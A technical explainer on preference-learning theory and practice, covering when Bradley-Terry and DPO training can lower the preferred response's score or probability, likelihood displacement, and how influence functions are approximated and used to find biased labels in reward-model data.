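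| Video | Tags | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| First | maths | −0.125 |
| Second | maths, music | −0.5 |
| Third | music | −0.375 |

The judgement itself lowers only the weight on music, because the two videos differ only in that tag. But the earlier comparison of the first and third videos ties the weight on maths to the weight on music, so the weight on maths falls a little too. Without earlier data, the first video's score would not have changed.

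The same failure can occur with two full category systems together, such as channel and language. In another counterexample, one system groups items 1, 2 and 3, and the other groups items 3, 4 and 5. For a particular comparison network, K₂₂ = 0.90 and K₂₃ = 0.95, so favouring item 2 over item 3 lowers item 2's score. All five feature lists already have the same length, so rescaling them to equal length, a natural response to the joke example, does not always prevent the failure.

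Giving each item its own remainder can keep the preferred answer's score from falling. In the joke example, a remainder with prior variance τ changes K_aa to 1 + τ and leaves K_ab at 2, so a's score no longer falls once τ reaches 1. With τ = 2, the refit after "a beats b" raises a's score by 0.24 and lowers b's by 0.94. However, the score of an uncompared answer d with the same features as a falls by 0.24, because the weight on jokes still becomes negative.

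Fageot and colleagues prove that this repair works for any features and any given comparison network if the remainders are large enough relative to the features. The size their proof requires grows with the number of items and depends on the network, so an analyst may have to adjust it as data arrive. Remainders that large may also leave the features with so little influence that the model hardly generalises.

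In simulations with 2 to 15 items and 1 to 15 features, random features were more likely to be good when there were many features per item, and much less likely when there were many items per feature. This makes sense because long random lists are nearly perpendicular to one another, which keeps K_ab small. Adding one free remainder per item made good features noticeably more common.

Two further simulations measured how accurately the models recovered known scores. With 25 items and 500 comparisons, a model that combined features with remainders had a smaller error than a model that used either alone. With 20 items in 10 categories, adding category features greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed to reach a given error. But the data came from scores with the same structure as the more accurate models, so these results show the value of correct features rather than of monotonicity.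 The random features in the first simulation did not guarantee monotonicity but still improved accuracy.

Asking for ratings instead of comparisons does not solve the problem either. Fageot and colleagues proved in *The Benefits of Diversity* that raising an item's rating never lowers its score relative to the neutral threshold, whatever the features. In the joke example, suppose a reader gives a thumbs-up to a, and the model treats this as a win over a threshold with prior variance 1. The refit raises a's score by 0.34 but b's by 0.67, since b has twice as many jokes. Only a better set of features would let the model learn that one joke is the right number.

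### From scores to probabilities

For a chatbot, the practical question is often how likely it is to give response a. If the scores are logits, the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities, then the probability of a is

π(a) = exp(s_a) / (sum over all responses w of exp(s_w)).

The denominator includes responses that nobody compared. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

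change in log π(a) = (change in s_a) − (sum over w of π(w) × change in s_w).

The probability of a rises only if the change in a's score is greater than the probability-weighted average change across all responses. A higher score for a isn't sufficient, because other responses may gain more, and it isn't necessary either.

Suppose a chatbot initially gives response a with probability 0.30, b with 0.10 and c with 0.60. After training on "a beats b", the probabilities are 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78. The ratio of a to b has risen from 3 to 10, so s_ab has increased by 1.2, but the chatbot now gives the preferred response less often. In the joke example, the probability of a also falls, but by less. If the three answers start with equal probabilities of about 0.33, the refit changes them to 0.32 for a, 0.21 for b and 0.47 for c.

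Bareilles and colleagues identify a property that rules this out. Fully pairwise monotonicity means that favouring a over b never lowers the score difference between a and any other item, not just b. In terms of K, the requirement for every other item w is

K_aa − K_ab ≥ K_wa − K_wb.

The probability of a is 1 / (1 + sum over w ≠ a of exp(−s_aw)). If every s_aw rises or stays the same, so does the probability. Models with one free score per item have this property, because a's score rises more than any other. The same argument applies to diffusion features, where the matrix has the same sign pattern. Bareilles and colleagues consider the property unlikely to hold for language models, even for tiny weights.

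In DPO, if the score omits the term that depends only on the prompt, a response's score rises exactly when its probability does, because the reference model is fixed. So if the preferred response's score falls, its probability falls too.

### One gradient step is not a refit

The analysis so far compares an old minimum with a new one. Many experiments on language models instead measure what happens after a single step of gradient descent on one comparison. With step size η, the step changes the parameters by

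Δθ = η × (1 − p) × g_ab.

This is the influence formula with H⁻¹ replaced by η times the identity matrix. The gap changes by η(1 − p) × g_abᵀg_ab, which is positive unless g_ab is zero. A sufficiently small step therefore raises s_ab in any differentiable model, even far from a minimum. It also raises a's own score if

∇s_a·∇s_a > ∇s_a·∇s_b.

Bareilles and colleagues state these conditions in their Theorem 5. When each item has its own free score, the gradients of different scores are perpendicular, so the step raises a's score, lowers b's and leaves the others unchanged.

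The step and the refit can move a single score in opposite directions. In the earlier example with accuracy and brevity as features, H was diagonal with entries 20 and 2. Suppose answer a has accuracy 3 and brevity 1, while b has accuracy 2 and brevity 2, so g_ab = (1, −1). The table shows the changes for a residual of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1.

| | Change in s_a | Change in s_b | Change in s_ab |
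|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| New minimum, first order | −0.175 | −0.45 | +0.275 |

The step raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on brevity by equal amounts, and a's score rises because a is more accurate than it is brief. Refitting to the new minimum moves the weight on brevity ten times as far as the weight on accuracy, because the earlier comparisons constrain accuracy much more tightly. Because a is somewhat brief, its score falls. A rise in a's score after one step therefore does not mean that it will also rise after a refit.

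Actual training runs lie in between. They process many comparisons together, usually rescale each parameter's steps, and often stop well before reaching a minimum.

Bareilles and colleagues used DPO to train six Llama models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked chatbot responses. The models were the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 3-billion and 1-billion versions of Llama 3.2, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned one. At every step, they recorded the scores of the chosen and rejected responses just before and after the update. Each score rose at some steps and fell at others. Base models followed the expected pattern more often than instruction-tuned models, but the authors describe this difference as far from robust.

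This experiment confirms that individual scores can move the wrong way during ordinary training. It doesn't test the theorems about minima, and those theorems don't explain the rises and falls it recorded.

### Likelihood displacement

By 2024 several research groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the responses it is supposed to encourage. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and defined it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

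Earlier papers attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, long responses, interactions between training examples or the supervised training that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on one prompt at a time, with responses of a single token, the unit of text a language model produces in one step. In each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the models to give the preferred answers and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

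| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Opposite or doubtful answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, the probability moved mostly to other spellings of "yes", so the displacement was harmless. In the other rows, the two answers had similar meanings, and some of the probability moved to answers with a different or opposite meaning. Models that skipped the supervised stage and models trained with IPO instead of DPO showed similar results.

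The explanation is similar to the one for the joke example. A language model's last layer stores a list of numbers for each token, and the token's logit is the inner product of that list with the model's hidden state, its internal summary of the text so far. The logit is therefore a linear score function with tokens as the items. A gradient step on "No beats Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' lists. Subtracting the lists cancels whatever the two words have in common, including most of what makes them negative answers. The remaining direction may have little in common with the list for "No", and it can point towards "Yes".

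For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let h_a be the sum of the model's hidden states over all positions in response a. Then

CHES = h_a·h_b − h_a·h_a.

The CHES score has the same form as the condition for a gradient step, with sums of hidden states in place of the score gradients. A high CHES score means that the preferred response is likely to lose probability. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely, which is a considerable simplification, but in real datasets the CHES score identified the comparisons that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

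The effect can make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with comparisons meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the comparisons with high CHES scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives how one DPO update changes each response's probability and finds that the preferred response can lose probability if it is similar to the rejected one. In an experiment in the same paper, the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one step on a single comparison raised the preferred response's probability and lowered the rejected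 one's, with a negligible effect on unrelated responses. The step also raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response that were not in the comparison. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests that it may cause displacement, since those paraphrases compete for the same probability.

A partial result in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) suggests that displacement can occur at the best possible solution, not only as a side effect of the training steps. DPO's loss is derived from a problem that rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving away from the reference model on any response. The paper proves that the same loss can also be derived from a problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. At any optimal solution of this second problem, the probability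 of every response in the data is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its probability under the reference model. The proof assumes that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, which is plausible because a prompt typically has only two responses in the data. A minimum of the DPO loss need not solve the second problem, but the loss does not rule out a minimum that does.

Pipano and colleagues then changed the penalty so that this proof of displacement no longer applies, and called the resulting method SquaredPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes through a dataset of Reddit summaries. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Over the same period, the DPO model's win rate against the original model fell from 51.8% to 34.7%, while the SquaredPO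 model's stayed at about 51%. Chosen responses still lost some probability under SquaredPO, and Pipano and colleagues proved only that their condition is necessary for preventing displacement, not that it is sufficient.

Two later papers, both from 2026, still treat the problem as open. *Gradient-Gated DPO* found that in a small model, Pythia-410M, both responses can lose probability while the gap between them grows, and that the lost probability goes mostly to outputs the model already favoured. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* calls displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants, and links it to pairs of similar responses.

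A common remedy for displacement is to add a supervised term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that with such a term, the preferred response's score stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 while the rejected response's score fell to −14.2. Although this prevented displacement, the model still lost ability on tasks outside its training target.

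With the supervised term, the loss of a new comparison depends on a's own probability as well as on s_ab, so its gradient no longer points along g_ab. The proof that s_ab must rise requires the gradient to point that way, so it doesn't cover these losses.

### Which property holds where

The table lists what a small extra weight on "a beats b" guarantees under the Bradley-Terry loss. The conditions in the second column apply at a minimum of the loss where the Hessian is positive definite. For a single gradient step, K uses the identity matrix in place of H⁻¹.

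| Property | Condition | Models that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise: s_ab does not fall | None beyond a smooth score function | Free scores, linear models and neural models, including DPO |
| Individual-score: s_a does not fall and s_b does not rise | K_aa ≥ K_ab and K_bb ≥ K_ab | Free scores with a Gaussian prior; linear models with good features, such as one category system with remainders |
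| Fully pairwise: s_aw does not fall for any other item w | K_aa − K_ab ≥ K_wa − K_wb for every w | Free scores with a Gaussian prior; linear models with diffusion features |
| Probability: π(a) does not fall | s_a rises at least as much as the probability-weighted average score | Any fully pairwise monotone model that turns scores into probabilities with the formula above; unlikely for language models |

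## Estimating influence in neural reward models

The influence formula, (1 − p) × ∇qᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab, is the same for a neural reward model as for a league table. But the inverse Hessian is too large to compute for a big network and often doesn't exist at the point where training stops, so analysts replace it with something simpler. Their choice of replacement affects the size of the estimate, sometimes its sign, and the kind of retraining whose effect it predicts.

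Engineers can avoid most of this by freezing the language model and training only the final linear layer. The scores are then linear in the parameters, and the earlier formulas apply unchanged. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, H has about 17 million entries and fits easily in memory. But for most reward models, engineers also train the layers below, which changes the features.

### Which assumptions fail

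In a typical case, Min and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B on 15,000 comparisons. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This left about 42 million trainable parameters, so H would have 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up 7 petabytes at four bytes per entry. The time to invert H grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

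Even with enough memory, the inverse might not exist. If we ignore the curvature of the network itself, each comparison curves the loss only in the direction of g_ab. So 15,000 comparisons can curve it in at most 15,000 directions, and without regularisation the other 41.9 million or so stay flat. The network's own curvature can curve the loss in some of these directions, but it may curve it downwards and make H indefinite. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports several flat or nearly flat directions (zero or near-zero eigenvalues) even in a toy model.

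Because of these flat directions, the loss also has many minima. Training from a new random start (a cold start) may reach a different minimum from training that continues from the current parameters (a warm start). The influence function describes a small movement away from the current parameters, so it is of little use for predicting the result of a cold start.

Engineers often stop training before the gradient reaches zero, so a refit combines the effect of the new comparison with the effect of further training. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, illustrate this with a partly trained classifier. When they deleted one data point and resumed training, the decision boundary moved everywhere.

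### When the model already fits every comparison

With preference data, a large network can often score the preferred response much higher in every training pair. As the score difference s_ab grows, the residual 1 − p and the curvature p(1 − p) both shrink towards zero at the same rate, roughly e^(−s_ab). The influence formula divides the residual by the curvature, so even damping that looks negligible can determine the estimate.

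Suppose a polite answer beat a rude one in each of 100 comparisons. The model's only parameter is s, the polite answer's score minus the rude answer's. The loss keeps falling as s grows and never reaches a minimum, so the final value of s depends only on when the engineer stopped training. The table shows the first-order estimate of the effect of one more comparison, with a damping term λ added to the Hessian H.

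| s when training stopped | Winner of the new comparison | No damping | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Polite | +0.011 | +0.011 | +0.010 |
| 2 | Rude | −0.084 | −0.084 | −0.077 |
| 5 | Polite | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| 5 | Rude | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.60 |
| 10 | Polite | +0.010 | +0.003 | +0.00005 |
| 10 | Rude | −220 | −69 | −1.0 |

The damping λ hardly affects the estimate at s = 2, but at s = 10 the estimated effect of a win for the rude answer ranges from −1 to −220, depending on λ. The data provide no basis for choosing one value of λ over another.

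Retraining to convergence on 100 polite wins and one rude win gives s = log(100) = 4.6, regardless of where the first run stopped. If it stopped at s = 10, the score would therefore fall by 5.4, and none of the three estimates is close to that. If it stopped at s = 2, the score would rise by 2.6 even though the new comparison went against the polite answer, because retraining also completes the unfinished first run.

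### Damping

Damping replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature h, the formula then divides by h + λ instead of h, so a completely flat direction contributes a finite amount. Bae and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss for moving away from the current parameters:

(λ/2) × (squared distance from the current parameters).

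If H has negative curvature, damping makes it positive definite only when λ is larger than the most negative eigenvalue in absolute terms.

Heavy damping can reverse the predicted change in a single score. In the earlier example with accuracy and brevity as features, H was diagonal with entries 20 and 2, and a win for a lowered a's own score by an estimated 0.175. With damping, the estimate becomes

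1.5/(20 + λ) − 0.5/(2 + λ).

This is zero at λ = 7 and positive for larger λ. As λ grows further, the damped inverse approaches I/λ, and the estimate becomes proportional to the effect of a single gradient step.

The estimated change in s_ab can't reverse sign in this way, because the earlier sign argument holds for any positive definite matrix used in place of H. A correct sign for this change is therefore not evidence that the matrix approximates H well.

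Published damping values also depend on whether the loss is summed or averaged over comparisons. A value of 0.01 for the mean loss over 8,500 comparisons corresponds to λ = 85 for the summed loss.

### Gauss-Newton curvature and gradient outer products

When scores are nonlinear in the parameters, each comparison adds two terms to the Hessian, p(1 − p) × g_ab g_abᵀ and −(1 − p) × ∇²s_ab. The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps only the first, which amounts to treating the scores as linear in the parameters near the current fit. G has no negative curvature, so G + λI is invertible for any positive λ.

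*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) lists cases in which the dropped part is small. One is a very wide network, whose outputs are nearly linear in its parameters during training. Another is a model with nearly perfect predictions, because the residual multiplies the dropped part. The second argument is weaker for preference models, because the dropped part doesn't become small relative to the retained part. As p approaches 1, the factor p(1 − p) on the retained part shrinks as fast as the factor 1 − p on the dropped part.

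A further simplification uses only the gradients of the training losses. For a win of a, the outer product of the gradient with itself is (1 − p)² × g_ab g_abᵀ. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, justify replacing the Hessian with the average of these outer products by an identity due to the statistician Maurice Bartlett. For a comparison that a wins with probability p, the expected weight on g_ab g_abᵀ is

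p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p),

which is the Gauss-Newton weight. The expectation uses the model's own probabilities, so the two matrices match on average only if the model is calibrated, meaning that responses with a predicted 90% chance of winning do win 90% of the time. The identity also requires the loss to be a negative log-likelihood, which rules out SLiC's hinge loss.

| Matrix | Weight at p = 0.99 if a won | Weight at p = 0.99 if b won |
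|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Gradient outer products | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

If the model were calibrated, b would win once for every 99 wins for a, and the weights in the second row would average 0.0099. If the model has instead fitted every training pair, b never wins, so the outer products understate the curvature by a factor of 99.

Kwon and colleagues set λ for each layer to one tenth of the average squared entry of its gradients, a common rule. For preference models, this makes the damping depend on the squared residual as well. In the polite-and-rude example at s = 10, outer products with this rule predict that one more polite win would raise s by 200, whereas the undamped Hessian gives 0.01. In this example, the error multiplies the estimates for all comparisons by the same factor, so their ranking is preserved even though their sizes are meaningless.

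### Making the inverse affordable

Analysts usually treat each layer of the network separately and ignore curvature that links layers. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) also assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the analyst can then invert two matrices with 4,096 rows each instead of one with 16.8 million rows. The independence assumption discards information, for instance about inputs that tend to occur with large errors. A variant, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but corrects the amount of curvature in each.

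Iterative solvers solve (H + λI)u = ∇q without forming the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Each multiplication takes two passes of backpropagation. LiSSA, one such method, converges only when its step size is small enough for the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Kwon and colleagues found LiSSA so unstable on large models that some runs produced invalid numbers.

The option that requires the least computation is to replace H with the identity matrix. The influence of one comparison on another is then the dot product of their gradients, a measure known as gradient similarity.

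Hong and colleagues tested whether these choices matter on small networks that classify 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, varying depth, width and training time. Better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the error came from K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, which EK-FAC is designed to correct. It wasn't obvious beforehand that a better Hessian would help, because influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks violate. It remains open whether the result carries over to a reward model a million times larger.

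### DataInf

DataInf, which Min and colleagues used for their reward model, needs no solver. Write v_i = (1 − p_i) × g_i for the residual of comparison i times the gradient of its score difference. The damped outer-product matrix for the mean loss is the average of v_i v_iᵀ + λI over all n comparisons. Inverting this average is expensive, but inverting a single term is easy, because the Sherman-Morrison identity applies. DataInf therefore swaps the two operations and replaces the inverse of the mean with the mean of the inverses:

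(mean of v_i v_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ mean of (v_i v_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) × (I − mean of v_i v_iᵀ / (λ + |v_i|²)).

For one layer, the estimated effect of adding comparison k on a quantity q is then

(1/nλ) × [∇q·v_k − mean over i of (∇q·v_i)(v_i·v_k) / (λ + |v_i|²)].

The factor 1/n is the weight of one comparison under a mean loss. The total estimate is the sum over layers. The bracketed terms are all dot products, so time and memory grow linearly with the number of parameters.

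Comparison k does not have to be in the training data. *CUPID* (2025), which selects demonstrations for training robots, gives a new example the same weight of 1/n and leaves it out of the Hessian.

Replacing the inverse of the mean with the mean of the inverses can introduce a large error. In a one-parameter model with λ = 0.1 and two comparisons whose squared gradients are 0 and 2, the inverse of the mean is 1/1.1 = 0.91, while the mean of the inverses is (10 + 0.48)/2 = 5.2. For the effect of a comparison on its own score difference, any error is an overestimate, because the mean of the inverses is never smaller than the inverse of the mean.

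The formula also limits how much curvature DataInf can correct for. Each matrix v_i v_iᵀ / (λ + |v_i|²) has a trace below 1, so the average of these matrices does too. DataInf therefore subtracts a total of less than 1 from the identity matrix, spread over all of a layer's directions, while the true damped inverse can subtract nearly 1 in each of up to n directions. This makes DataInf close to gradient similarity, with a noticeable correction only in the few directions that many comparisons share.

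Kwon and colleagues proved that the difference between the two matrices grows at most with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend DataInf for LoRA. They also measured its accuracy on RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for them to compute the damped outer-product formula exactly, without the swap. On a paraphrase dataset, with the smallest LoRA matrices, DataInf's influence values had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for gradient similarity and 0.45 for LiSSA. The correlation generally fell as the LoRA matrices grew. Computing 4,500 influence values on another dataset took 13 seconds with DataInf and more than three hours with the exact formula.

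They then flipped 20% of the training labels and used the influence values to find the flipped ones. DataInf was sometimes better at this than the formula it approximates. Success at finding wrong labels therefore doesn't show that a method computes influence accurately.

### What the estimate approximates

Bae and colleagues asked why influence estimates for neural networks agree so poorly with retraining. They split the disagreement into five parts:

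1. the difference between a cold start and a warm start;
2. the penalty that damping implies for moving away from the current parameters;
3. the effect of the unfinished training;
4. the error from treating the response to a change in weight as a straight line;
5. the error of the solver.

The first three parts were the largest in every neural network they tested. They regard these three as differences between questions and only the last two as errors.

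They then defined an objective to which the damped Gauss-Newton estimate does correspond, the proximal Bregman response function. For an added comparison and the Bradley-Terry loss, it is the set of parameters that minimises

The objective is the sum of three terms: the divergence between old and new win probabilities, summed over the old comparisons; the loss on the new comparison; and λ/2 times the squared distance from the current parameters.

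The divergence is Kullback-Leibler, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The objective no longer includes the verdicts of the old comparisons. It trains the model to fit the new comparison while keeping its existing predictions, including the wrong ones, and staying near its current parameters.

Without the new comparison, the current parameters minimise this objective exactly, even if the engineer stopped training early. The curvature there is G + λI. The implicit function theorem then gives

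dθ/dε = (1 − p) × (G + λI)⁻¹ g_ab.

The damped Gauss-Newton formula is therefore an exact derivative, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) emphasises, but of a different kind of refit. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which extended the method to models with about 50 billion parameters, interprets the formula this way. So does the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which notes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

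To test the interpretation, Bae and colleagues deleted one random training image at a time from a set of handwritten digits, 20 times for each network. The table shows the correlation between the estimated change in test loss and the change after each kind of retraining.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
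| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

All five parts of the disagreement were small for regularised logistic regression. For a two-layer transformer language model trained for ten epochs, the largest part came from unfinished training.

In the polite-and-rude example, more damping brings the first-order estimate closer to the proximal Bregman response but moves that response further from a full refit. Suppose training stopped at s = 10 and the rude answer wins the added comparison. A full refit gives a fall of 5.4. With λ = 1, the proximal response is a fall of 0.99 and the first-order estimate is 1.0. With λ = 0.01, the proximal response is a fall of 5.3, close to the refit, but the first-order estimate is 69. Bae and colleagues found the same trade-off in their networks.

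"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" suggests judging influence estimates against the proximal Bregman response, since finding influential or mislabelled examples doesn't require exact retraining results. This standard is reasonable for finding such examples, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know what scores the next version of a reward model will assign, because the engineer will produce that version by ordinary training.

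### Finding biased labels in a reward model

Min and colleagues used influence estimates to look for bias in preference data towards longer answers and towards sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. For each experiment, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in the first experiment so that the longer answer won, and 4.17% in the second to favour the more sycophantic answer, as rated by GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro.

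They then trained a reward model on each dataset for four epochs and estimated how much each training comparison raised the loss on a validation set. The validation set for length had 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter answer won, and the one for sycophancy had 171 in which the less sycophantic answer won.

To save storage, the researchers compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. The method shuffles the entries, gives each a random sign, divides them into equal bins and adds up each bin. This preserves dot products on average, with a typical error of about 0.4% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. For 100,000 comparisons, compression cut storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes and computing time from 28.8 hours to about 11. The compressed gradients worked about as well as the full ones for detecting bias.

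The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen flipped comparison has a higher score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
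| Mahalanobis distance from the validation data | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The influence estimates also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini-1.5-Pro did at the same rate of false alarms.

Even with an AUC of 0.8, the flagged comparisons need a lot of checking. At the threshold that catches 80% of the labels flipped for length, the method also flags about a third of the unflipped ones. Roughly 790 of the 5,500 flagged comparisons, or one in seven, are flipped.

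The method also found doubtful labels in the original data. Min and colleagues trained on the unmodified labels and took the 100 comparisons estimated to be most harmful. They then asked four people, two of whom had co-written the paper, to choose the better answer in each comparison without seeing the original label.

| Validation set | Comparisons checked | Label judged wrong | Label judged right | Tie |
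|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers preferred | 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Short answers preferred | 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Less sycophantic answers preferred | 100 most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Less sycophantic answers preferred | 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The results depend heavily on the validation set. When the longer answers had won in the validation set, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.202, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the detector flagged comparisons that favoured short answers and so conflicted with that set. Another validation set used 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which has different prompts and responses from a newer model. The AUC was 0.620, even though the shorter answer had won in all of them. A small validation set was enough if it matched the training data, with performance levelling off at about 50 comparisons for length and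 100 for sycophancy.

Min and colleagues also retrained the reward model after reversing the labels estimated to be most harmful. In the length experiment, reversing 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy on the short-answer validation set from 49.9% to 64.1% and lowered it on the long-answer set from 44.9% to 38.1%. A model trained on the original labels scored 58.5% and 41.8% on the same two sets. Reversing labels therefore overcorrected the artificial bias and pushed the model towards short answers.

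Across the short-answer and long-answer sets, which together make up the whole validation split, even the model trained on the original labels was right only about 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Retraining confirms that the estimates point in the right direction on the targeted set, but it doesn't show that following them produces a better reward model overall.

Min and colleagues also used influence estimates to guide a simulated labeller, Bob, towards the standards of an expert, Alice. Both labelled responses from HelpSteer2 by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but with different weights. Min and colleagues estimated how each of Bob's 8,218 labels affected the loss on 432 comparisons labelled by Alice, then adjusted Bob's weights to separate the helpful labels from the harmful ones. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. The simulation leaves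 out the possibility that real labellers may also disagree about how correct or coherent an answer is.

### Pruning and selecting comparisons

If influence estimates can find harmful comparisons, removing those comparisons should improve the model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested this in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, using TL;DR, a dataset of human choices between two summaries. To save computing time, they kept about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries and left out the text being summarised. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA and estimated each comparison's average influence on 100 validation pairs, using an iterative solver with damping of 0.01. Then they removed the most harmful comparisons and retrained from the original checkpoint.

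Removing 10% of the comparisons produced the largest gain in accuracy, 1.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy between 50% and 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Removing 15% of the comparisons gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them. Gradient similarity did no better than random removal at finding harmful comparisons.

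Gradient similarity was better than the influence estimates at identifying helpful comparisons, the reverse of the result for harmful ones. Removing the 30% of comparisons it ranked most helpful lowered the retrained model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence estimate lowered it only to about 56%. The two methods' rankings overlapped heavily for the most harmful comparisons but very little for the most helpful.

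Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the loss curves more sharply around harmful examples, so the Hessian matters more there. Solver error is another possible explanation. They used conjugate gradients, which is designed for a fixed matrix, but they estimated the matrix from a new batch of 20 comparisons at each step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied data selection for DPO in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. They measured gradient similarity as the dot product of each comparison's gradient with the average validation gradient. In their sign convention, a positive score means the comparison helps.

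Researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, divided the comparisons into thirds by score, and continued training on each third separately. Training on the lowest third made the models worse on test data. Training on the highest third lowered the test loss at first but later raised it, while the average score difference kept growing, a sign that the models were fitting some pairs at the expense of others. Training on the middle third improved the models steadily.

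Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparisons with medium influence are the most valuable, and attribute this to the validation set being an imperfect guide to human preferences. Another explanation is that influence estimates are accurate only for small changes in a comparison's weight, while they trained repeatedly on a third of the data. Comparisons that all shift the model in the same direction can improve it at first and then shift it too far.

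Their estimates took almost ten hours for the 5,000 comparisons on Llama-3.2-1B. They therefore developed a substitute that needs no gradients and took five minutes. It combines the score difference with how much lower a comparison's loss is under a second model, trained on the validation set, than under the current model. Training on the 50% to 64% of the data that it selected raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all the data. Because both quantities depend on the current model, a comparison that helps one model can harm another.

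*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) adapts LESS, another gradient-similarity method, to DPO. The method rescales each gradient as the Adam optimiser would and averages the scores over several points in training. The validation set contained 150 prompts, each with a harmful response marked as preferred, so a high score pointed to training comparisons that encouraged harmful compliance. The averaged score measures how a comparison pushed the model during one training run and is not meant to predict the result of a refit.

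### Evidence from language models retrained without the data

A more direct check is to retrain a model without the data that ought to matter. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this for ordinary language models with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model twice, once on all the data and once without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For each test question that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern or fact.

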